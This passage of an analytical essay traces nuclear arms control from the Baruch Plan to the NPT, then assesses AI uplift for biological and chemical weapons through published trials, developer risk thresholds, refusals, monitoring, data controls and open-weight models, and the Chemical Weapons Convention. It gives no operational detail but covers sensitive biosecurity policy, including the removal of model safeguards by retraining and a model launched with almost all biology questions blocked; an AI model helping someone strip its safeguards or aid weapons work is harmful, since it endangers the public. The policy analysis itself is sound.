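Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty. *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) proposed to outlaw the atomic bomb itself. Governments would destroy all finished and unfinished atomic weapons within three months, according to *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (Nuremberg Media, 2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow. International control would come afterwards.

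This was a purpose-based ban of the kind the board had given up on, since nations would keep their own mines and reactors. Gromyko at first had little interest in inspection. In July he told a private meeting that its importance was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. He wanted the Security Council to deal with violators, with the veto still in place.

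The Soviet position softened somewhat that autumn. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned his government on 12 October that it seemed to oppose any verification. Within a month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. The cables appear in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, with commentary by the historian David Holloway.

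The two governments still disagreed about the order of the steps, and each proposed the sequence that would put it at less risk if the process broke down halfway. Under Baruch's sequence, the United States would still have had bombs at that point, while the Soviet Union might have lost control of its uranium. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have had no bombs and no way to know whether the Soviet Union was building some.

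In June 1948, Dmitry Manuilsky, who represented Soviet Ukraine, accused the Americans of replacing "control over men's actions by control over things". He said the danger came from the people who made and dropped bombs, not from ore. He argued that nobody had thought it necessary to control the world's chemical industry before banning poison gas. If Chicago wanted to stop the slaughter of cattle, he said, it would forbid the slaughter, and only a butcher trying to avoid the ban would suggest first controlling the ore used to make knives.

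The comparison with iron is weak because uranium had few important uses outside atomic energy in 1948, while iron had many. It also ignores the board's point that mines are easier to detect than intentions. But controlling a material makes sense only if it has few enough other uses, and Manuilsky was right that chemical weapons might be a harder case.

### The votes of 1946 to 1948

Some histories say that the Soviet Union vetoed the Baruch Plan and others that it abstained. Both are right, about different votes.

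| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission | First report, with Baruch's proposals | 10 | None | Soviet Union, Poland |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | American draft approving the majority's plan | 9 | Soviet Union, Ukraine | None |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Canadian draft sending the reports to the General Assembly | 9 | None | Soviet Union, Ukraine |

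No member had a veto in the Commission, so the abstentions in the 1946 vote did not block its report. A newspaper article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* dates the vote to 30 December, while the Department of Energy's *International Control* dates it to 31 December, the day the report went to the Security Council. The Council could have acted on the report but asked for a second one instead.

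The veto came eighteen months later. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) records that the American draft failed because one of the two votes against it came from a permanent member. Canada then proposed simply passing the papers on. Gromyko insisted that this was also a matter of substance, which he could have vetoed, but he abstained. The voting summary for *Security Council resolution 52* (1948) confirms the result.

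Washington had expected this. Eleven days earlier the State Department (1948) had instructed its delegation by telegram to use the debate to show the world that the Soviet Union was refusing a sound plan. The telegram set out what to do after a veto and called a Soviet vote in favour "unlikely". By then the Americans were mainly preparing for a debate in the General Assembly. The Commission did nothing after July 1949, and the Assembly dissolved it in 1952.

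### Explanations of the failure

Summerscales attributes much of the rejection to Baruch's terms. In his account, Soviet leaders were cautiously interested in the board's March report but rejected the June plan immediately. The veto clause made refusal easy, but Moscow disliked the order of the stages at least as much, and that order was already in the March report.

Stalin had also begun his crash bomb programme in August 1945, before there was any American plan to reject. Holloway points out that the care Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took over their UN proposals does not show that they wanted an agreement. They also had reason to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Some forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko's son reported the remark in a biography, so it is second-hand, but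 it is fairly good evidence because it contradicts what Gromyko had argued in public at the time.

Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Truman refused to do so without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, which no inspectorate could have provided. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 his administration had lost any hope it had for international control. Nobody knows whether the United States would have kept its side of the bargain, because the Soviet Union never agreed to it.

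Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. If so, a more tactful Baruch would have changed the tone of the talks but probably not their result. This seems the best reading, but it rests on one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

Oppenheimer took a similar view in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1948. He called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part of a true answer", but also wanted Americans to ask why they had not succeeded. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer thought the United States should have approached Soviet leaders directly at the highest level, and he criticised politicians who advocated openness while guarding secrets. He dismissed the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

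International ownership made agreement harder still. Philip Jessup, the American delegate, told the Security Council in 1948 that the Soviet Union had rejected the majority's plan as an infringement of its sovereignty but had not shown that it would be ineffective. Under the plan, an international body would have owned mines and power stations on Soviet soil and decided how many there should be. Barnard and colleagues had hoped that a common enterprise would reduce rivalry between nations, but governments already needed considerable trust in each other to set one up.

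### From ownership to inspection

By the time President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in December 1953, the United States and the Soviet Union both had large weapons programmes. He suggested that they contribute fissile material to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for peaceful use. The United States would also share nuclear know-how with countries that promised not to build weapons. Eisenhower kept the board's hope for civilian atomic energy and its idea of an international stockpile, but he dropped the ban on national plants and left disarmament for later.

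The IAEA opened in 1957. Its statute let it hold and supply nuclear material, but countries preferred to buy directly from one another, and inspection became its main job. The agency has one small stockpile, enough low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan to fuel about one large power reactor. It depends on others for some of the expertise the board wanted an international body to have. For example, its inspectors learn to use their measuring instruments at Los Alamos, a national weapons laboratory.

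Europe has tried parts of the board's remedy. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, a European body legally owns the fissile material in its members' civil industries. But members keep the right to use it, and France made its bombs outside the arrangement, so legal ownership by itself has changed little. Urenco, founded in the early 1970s by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, came closer to the board's idea because its members run enrichment plants together. It has worked well as a business, but A. Q. Khan, who had worked for one of its contractors, took its centrifuge designs to Pakistan. The board had expected the Authority to train skilled people in many countries, and one of them might have done the same.

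Civil aid also contributed directly to weapons. In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes only, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The case clearly illustrates the board's objection to purpose-based bans. Summerscales also lists France and Pakistan among the countries that turned peaceful assistance into weapons. They are weaker examples, since France made its plutonium in reactors of its own design and Pakistan's first bombs relied on Khan's centrifuges. Israel is a clearer case of foreign help, but its reactor at Dimona came from a secret deal with France rather than from Atoms for Peace.

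The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Its other members had to accept inspection. The treaty thus created a lasting form of the inequality that the Soviet Union had refused to accept even temporarily in 1946. By the time the Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, it had bombs of its own.

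Export controls came next, in the early 1970s, when a group of supplier governments called the Zangger Committee began listing goods that members would sell only under IAEA safeguards. India's test then led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has nearly fifty members and also covers equipment with civilian uses. These governments took the idea of controlling material things from the 1946 proposals, but the sellers agreed on the rules without the buyers. In this respect the controls look more like Groves's Combined Development Trust than like the Authority. Members can also relax the rules for political reasons, as they did in 2008 when they exempted India from the group's main condition.

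### Nine nuclear-armed states

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not admit having them. China became the fifth in 1964, and only four of the nine have followed in the more than sixty years since. Kennedy had warned that there could be fifteen or twenty by the 1970s, but there were about seven at the end of that decade.

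Several countries abandoned nuclear weapons or their efforts to build them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil and Libya stopped weapons work at various stages.

The control of materials does not explain all this. Japan has enough separated plutonium for thousands of bombs, excellent engineers and dangerous neighbours, yet it has not built one. Germany, Canada and the Netherlands could have had weapons decades ago. Most of these countries have an American security guarantee, many of their voters strongly oppose the bomb, and some of their governments never showed much interest. Barnard and colleagues had called the incentive to develop atomic energy overwhelming, but for most governments the incentive to turn it into weapons has not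 been. This suggests that Kennedy's forecast was wrong mainly because he counted the countries that could build a bomb instead of those that wanted to.

Fewer countries wanted a bomb and could not get one. Libya and Iraq are the best examples. Controls on materials and equipment helped stop both, along with poor management and, in Iraq's case, war. Controls did not stop South Africa, which had its own uranium and built its own enrichment plant despite an embargo. It gave up its weapons when its political situation changed.

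The causes are often hard to separate. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States could make it cancel the purchase because South Korea depended on American troops, but Washington would have had much less to demand if there had been no plant to cancel. Controls also affect whether a government wants a bomb, since one that faces ten years of expensive work and would have to break a treaty may never seriously consider it.

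The experience of Argentina and Brazil partly supports the board's view of rivalry. Both had secret enrichment programmes in the 1980s. As relations improved, they opened their plants to each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The agency owns no mines or reactors. Cooperation seems to have reduced suspicion without the common ownership that the board thought necessary, although the two governments had already decided to build friendly relations.

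Premise 5 is therefore too strong if a sound system means one that keeps the number of nuclear-armed states small. Inspectors, export rules and alliances have kept the number small without an international owner. The board also wanted a world in which no government could start an atomic war without giving the others about a year's notice. No arrangement since 1946 has come close to achieving this, and the United States and Russia can each launch hundreds of warheads within minutes.

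## Whether AI makes biological and chemical knowledge impossible to contain

The scarcity of fissile material keeps small groups from building a nuclear bomb, however much they know. Nobody can count on a similar shortage in biology, because disease organisms occur in nature and reproduce. Would-be attackers must therefore be held back largely by a lack of knowledge and skill, which makes Premise 1, that knowledge will spread, more worrying in biology than it was for nuclear weapons.

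It has long been impossible to keep knowledge of biological and chemical weapons from governments. Several states ran biological or chemical weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and much of the science they used is now in university libraries. Individuals and small groups have had access to the same libraries but have seldom managed to do much with them. AI might change that. Researchers measure its effect as uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other sources alone.

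### Facts, troubleshooting and new designs

Published facts are probably the least important of the several kinds of knowledge that AI could spread. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, can find a scientific paper, translate it and explain it to someone who could not have followed it alone. This saves time and gives more people an idea of where to begin, but the same facts were already available in a good library.

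AI help with troubleshooting could matter much more. When an experiment fails, a beginner often has no idea why, while a supervisor who has seen the same failure before may fix it in a minute. A model that can do this from a description or a photograph supplies some of the know-how that Klaus Fuchs could not pass to the Soviet Union in documents. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, treats this lowering of barriers as the most immediate misuse risk. If models do this on a large scale, premise 1 will apply to individuals as well as to states, which could always develop the know-how by hiring a few thousand people and giving them time.

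AI might also produce designs that nobody has thought of. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange described AI-designed genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people. The most unusual differed by 7 per cent from anything known in nature, and the designs worked better in the laboratory than the best natural ones. Secrecy cannot protect a design that does not exist until somebody asks a model for it, and new designs would leave gaps in any control that relies on a list of known organisms or toxic chemicals. For now, they would mostly help people who already have a good laboratory, because somebody still has to make and test them.

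### Trials of written planning and problem-solving

The 2024 trials found very little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) summarises the two best known. RAND, a research institute, randomly assigned fifteen teams to plan a biological attack on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64, meaning chance alone would often produce a gap that large). However, the models dated from the summer of 2023, and fifteen teams were too few to detect anything but a large effect. OpenAI also found no significant effect when it tested GPT-4 on a hundred biologists and biology students.

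Stronger results followed within about a year. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had a version of its Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, call the uplift notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put its next model under stricter protections. But groups this small cannot give a precise estimate, and a highly graded plan may still fail in practice.

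Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, then ran a larger trial on eight sets of biology problems that people could do at a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using several leading models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

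Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to just over 17 per cent with them, a little more than a threefold increase. This is a large effect, although novices with models still got about five answers in six wrong. Most people quote the result as novices with models being 4.16 times more accurate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats it in that form, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer.

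On a test of practical virology, novices using AI models averaged 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for novices without them and 22 per cent for experts without them. The experts may have been at a disadvantage because they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On most of the tests where Zhang and colleagues could make the comparison, the best model working alone scored higher than novices using models, so the novices were often making the models' answers worse.

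In one long virology exercise, novices with models scored slightly worse than those without (0.53 against 0.58). Everyone had received the most important published paper at the start, so the models had less to find for them. This suggests that part of the uplift elsewhere came from locating published facts. The evidence is weak, because some models refused to help and the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

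Trained people may gain more from AI than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the plausible reason that someone with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In a 2026 Anthropic test of 33 biologists with doctorates, those using Claude Mythos Preview earned 64% of the available marks for planning tasks, against 37% for those with only the internet, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers have been wrong to focus on novices, since experts need much less help to become dangerous and will reach that point first.

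### Laboratory trials

Laboratory trials are rarer because they are slow and expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which ten Los Alamos employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory, attempted a common but complex procedure. Some had an AI system and the internet, and others had only the internet. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but a trial with only ten people was unlikely to produce a significant result.

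The best evidence comes from a much larger trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. By then, OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. One of the trial's researchers, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), says he wanted to know whether a novice could "actually use AI to perform wet-lab tasks they could not otherwise perform".

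Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, the separate programs that normally block dangerous exchanges. The participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no protocols or help from staff. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

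Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. On the separate task of keeping human cells alive, 69 per cent of the model group and 55 per cent of the others succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower chance of success with models) to 2.62.

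This null result is rather weak. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the real rates were near 6, which made the sample too small. They calculated that they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial does make a very large effect from those models unlikely. This matters because forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift.

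Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those who used the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in *Bio hazards*, a press article on the trials, that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

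Rodriguez, Mak and Admans followed up this last point for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock and then join them. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, which made it look as though poor manual skill was the problem. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of these 29 (41 per cent) finished the task.

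Much of what had looked like missing know-how was therefore bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41 per cent probably overstates how well everyone else would have done had they chosen correctly, since the people who did may also have been more careful at the bench. A repeat with today's models would not necessarily show a large uplift, because the same novices would still have to act on the better advice. Even so, the trial gives little reassurance about models released since.

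### The know-how argument for biological weapons

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has made the fullest case that a lack of know-how has held back biological weapons programmes more than a lack of materials or facts. Her evidence comes partly from oral histories of Cold War programmes. She discusses why such programmes face difficulties that nuclear ones do not in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea. Plutonium behaves the same way in any laboratory, but living organisms change, and a method that works at one site may fail at another for reasons nobody there can identify.

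Success has therefore depended on teams that stayed together for years and on managers who let them share what they learned, which is hard to do in secret. The Soviet Union managed it with a huge organisation. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks failed.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, applies a similar argument to AI. It criticises assessments that focus on explicit knowledge, the kind a chatbot can supply, and neglect the work of fitting the stages of development together and keeping an organisation running. It argues that governments should try to disrupt how would-be weapons makers gain expertise before regulating each new technology.

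The Active Site trial barely tests the organisational half of this case. Its participants worked alone on separate tasks, with materials and equipment that others had bought. They did not have to recruit colleagues, hide the work or turn a laboratory product into a weapon. Their failures are consistent with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, but even if most of them had succeeded, she could still have replied that the trial left out the hard parts.

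The trial bears more directly on her claims about individual skill, where its results are mixed. More than half of the people without models learned to keep cells alive from videos and web pages, although the researchers had expected this to be hard because students usually learn it from a mentor. But *Bio hazards* also reports her view that a user who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad, which describes the 2025 participants very well. That problem shrinks as models make fewer mistakes.

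Other biologists think the tacit knowledge barrier is overrated. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with SecureBio colleagues, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term covers everything from handling a pipette, which people can learn in days or weeks, to diagnosing an undocumented failure, which takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the easier skills. The disagreement is mostly about that claim, which nobody can responsibly prove in public. Their evidence, such as the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022, shows that basic laboratory skill is common, but not that it is enough for misuse.

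In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined amateur can acquire practical chemistry skills. It is weaker evidence about biology, where the material is alive and less predictable. We also cannot infer from a single success how many people tried and gave up.

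Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about know-how seems strongest for the weapons that states wanted, which had to be reliable, storable and available in quantity. A group that needed only one crude attack could do without much of what the Soviet programme spent years building. The argument is weaker for chemistry, because chemical reactions are easier to repeat than biological cultures, but the trials so far have been almost entirely about biology.

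### What developers conclude about their models

Under Anthropic's thresholds, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for rare experts, above all in making new ones. In 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. In June it had called the CB-2 decision for Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards.

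These findings sound more alarming than the laboratory trial partly because the burden of proof is different. Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education. In its safety report *ChatGPT agent* the same year, OpenAI treated the new product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, while conceding that it had no definitive evidence that the product reached that level. A scientist testing for an effect assumes there is none until the data show otherwise, while a cautious developer assumes there is a risk until the data rule it out, so they can treat the same model differently without either being wrong.

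The ratings are also companies' judgements of their own products. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, points out that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May and asks for more tests with human participants and for independent assessments. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, discusses the gap between such tests and any estimate of actual danger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* also acknowledges this gap, describing the company's estimates of harm as highly uncertain because there is so little historical or empirical data.

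### Refusals, monitoring and restricted data

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can still try to hold knowledge back by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, screening conversations with classifiers, and closing the accounts of suspicious users. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this achieves much, because almost 90 per cent of their participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. But many of their questions came from academic tests, which a model may have had little reason to refuse, so the figure is poor evidence of how well safeguards work against someone who asks for help with a weapon.

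Barnard and colleagues would have recognised the harder problem, which is that a vaccine researcher and a murderer may ask how a virus spreads in identical words. A rule against helping with weapons is therefore a purpose-based ban, and whoever enforces it has to guess at intentions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes this difficulty. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which amounts to an activity-based ban on conversation, and has since been looking for ways to restore access for legitimate researchers. Banning a whole activity was tolerable for uranium mining in 1946 because few people needed to do it, but a great many people need to ask about biology.

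One answer is to check who the user is rather than what they ask. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiers of access to specialised biological models in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). Riskier tools would require stricter checks on the user's identity and purpose.

Monitoring sometimes detects worrying research. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that might have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that the company blocked the users although no law required it to. The users were scientists, whom a novice trial leaves out. Monitoring gives a government something like the warning that the 1946 board wanted from an illegal mine, but the warning is much less clear and comes only if the suspect chooses a monitored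 model.

Another group of researchers would intervene earlier, by controlling the data from which models learn. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels for information about disease organisms, with tighter controls at the higher levels. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in Science in February 2026, proposes that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data, reassess the restrictions regularly and leave almost everything else open. The main targets are new data that link changes in a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the idea to the rules for sensitive health records and reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed it. They endorsed the principle of data controls, at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar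 meeting on genetic engineering, before the detailed proposal came out.

There is some evidence that withholding data works. When developers trained two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, without certain viral data, both did substantially worse on tasks involving those viruses. Such data resembles fissile material in that producing it takes a well-equipped laboratory and a few institutions could hold most of it. But data can be copied. A thief who takes plutonium leaves the owner with less of it and has to carry it past guards, whereas one leaked dataset could supply every developer in the world.

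The proposal also cannot restrict what scientists have already published, and it could hinder researchers during an epidemic, when they most need to share this kind of information. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines the second problem. An emergency exemption would help, but officials would have to grant it within days. Even so, data controls look like a better use of secrecy than most, because they would cover a small amount of information that does not exist yet, whereas the Atomic Energy Act tried to classify a whole subject.

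### Open-weight models

All the controls on hosted models depend on a company between the user and the model. With an open-weight model, there is no such company. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. Nobody monitors the conversations or can withdraw the model later. Users can also retrain it to stop refusing, often cheaply.

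Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large open-weight model that the American company released in November. Reflection argues that openness improves safety because outside researchers can inspect a model and find its flaws. In the company's own tests, Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9 per cent of harmful requests. That figure is for the model as released, before anyone has modified it. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data would be harder to undo than these refusals, but Reflection leaves filtering for particular harms to future models.

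Reflection AI rates Beam's risk as Limited for both biological and chemical weapons, by which it means that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. This standard is reasonable for a single release, since withholding Beam would achieve little if an equally capable model were already available. But it does not limit how much the risk can grow over a series of releases. If each of ten models is 10 per cent more helpful to an attacker than the last, no single release makes a material difference, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times as helpful as the one that preceded the first (1.1¹⁰). A Limited rating also doesn't show whether Beam would count as CB-1 on Anthropic's scale, which is based on a model's own capabilities rather than a comparison with other models.

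Open-weight models have usually trailed the best hosted ones by months rather than years. If that continues, refusals and monitoring on hosted models can delay access to a new capability for roughly that long. That is much shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs, though it may be long enough to fix a specific weakness if governments know which one.

Premise 1 therefore holds for published facts in biology and chemistry, as it did before AI. It is becoming true of troubleshooting knowledge, at least the part that people can put into words or pictures, and open-weight models will make that part very hard to take back. Manual skill and the ability to run a long, secret project still spread slowly. New data is the only kind of knowledge that governments could realistically restrict to a few people for years.

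### Whether developers rank nuclear risk lower

If developers accepted the 1946 argument, they would worry more about biological weapons than nuclear ones, because a model cannot supply uranium. Some of their risk categories fit this reasoning. Reflection tracks biological and chemical weapons but has no nuclear category. OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent covered biology and chemistry, as do Anthropic's CB thresholds. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* does not fit, since it puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category. Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4 also covered nuclear weapons.

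None of these companies appears to have said that it ranks nuclear risk lower because bomb material is scarce, and they may have treated it separately for other reasons. The Atomic Energy Act makes weapon designs "born classified", so a private firm cannot easily write a serious test of a model's bomb-making ability or hire people to grade the answers. Biology has no equivalent law, so companies can study and report biological risk much more easily. The categories are compatible with the 1946 reasoning, which would justify ranking nuclear risk lower for small groups, but they are not good evidence that anyone applied it.

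## Chemical weapons and the control of precursors

The ingredients of chemical weapons are far easier to buy than uranium. Dmitry Manuilsky was right in 1948 that nobody had tried to control the chemical industry before banning poison gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but left governments free to make and store it. Since 1997 a stronger treaty has banned the weapons themselves and subjected chemical factories to inspection. This treaty provides a second test of premises 2 to 5, this time with abundant materials.

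### Ingredients with lawful markets

Premise 2 fails for chemical weapons, which have little in common except that they are poisonous. Chlorine and phosgene attack the lungs, mustard agent burns the skin, and nerve agents such as sarin and VX stop the body from controlling its muscles. No single substance goes into all of them, and industry uses the elements they contain everywhere, so in the board's terms those elements are much closer to clay than to uranium.

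Control has to work through precursors, the chemicals from which people make a toxic agent. A few have hardly any use outside weapons, and governments can watch those closely. Manufacturers use others in large quantities to make pesticides, plastics, inks and medicines. Chemists can often make the same agent in more than one way, so losing one precursor tends to delay a weapons programme and raise its costs without ending it.

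Premise 3 holds somewhat better, because a government that wants enough agent for a war needs a factory. But that factory looks like many others. In the 1980s Iraq ran its chemical weapons programme under the name State Establishment for Pesticide Production. An ordinary factory can also be mistaken for a weapons plant. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, because the Clinton administration believed it was involved in making nerve agent. The main public evidence was a single soil sample, and many outside experts came to doubt the claim. As with lawful uranium mines, finding such a plant is weak evidence of a weapons programme when most plants like it have legitimate uses.

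### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the convention's inspections.

Article II of the treaty counts every toxic chemical and every precursor as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A waterworks, for example, may store tonnes of chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon once somebody loads it into a bomb.

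This is mainly a purpose-based ban, the kind that Barnard and colleagues thought would put an enormous strain on good faith. The negotiators had little choice, since no government would have closed its chemical industry or handed it to a world body. But the wording on types and quantities improves on the sort of ban the board had in mind, because inspectors can weigh a stock more easily than they can judge a government's intentions. A government could plausibly claim to keep a little nerve agent for testing gas masks, but not fifty tonnes.

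The treaty also lists particular chemicals in three schedules. According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the Convention, the negotiators chose them by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial value. The schedules determine which chemicals a country must report and which plants inspectors may routinely visit, but they do not define what the treaty bans.

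| Group | Typical chemicals | Plants report above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard agent, with little or no peaceful use | Nearly all production, beyond small laboratory amounts | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Precursors and agents with modest commercial uses | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
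| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and others that industry uses in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Most of the ordinary chemical industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The rules for Schedule 1 come close to an activity-based ban. A member may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. A factory making sarin in bulk is therefore a violation, whatever its owner says the sarin is for. The lower limit for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine slightly resembles the board's approach, because it singles out plants by the elements they handle, but it is a very weak control compared with owning the mines.

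In a normal year the OPCW makes about 240 industrial inspections, and nearly 5,000 sites are open to them. If it picked sites at random, a given plant would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of a visit in ten years. The real odds vary a good deal because inspectors go more often to plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals.

The treaty provides challenge inspections for suspicions that routine visits cannot settle. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Formally, this goes further than anything the IAEA can do, but no government asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. An accusation harms relations between states that have other business with each other, and an inspection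 that found nothing would help a guilty government that had removed the evidence in time.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that governments modelled the OPCW on the IAEA. The OPCW has the same relation to premise 5 as the IAEA does. It owns no factories and makes nothing, but it has a network of designated laboratories that must keep passing its proficiency tests. It has therefore partly met the board's objection that a mere police force would not understand the work.

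### Export licences and the Australia Group

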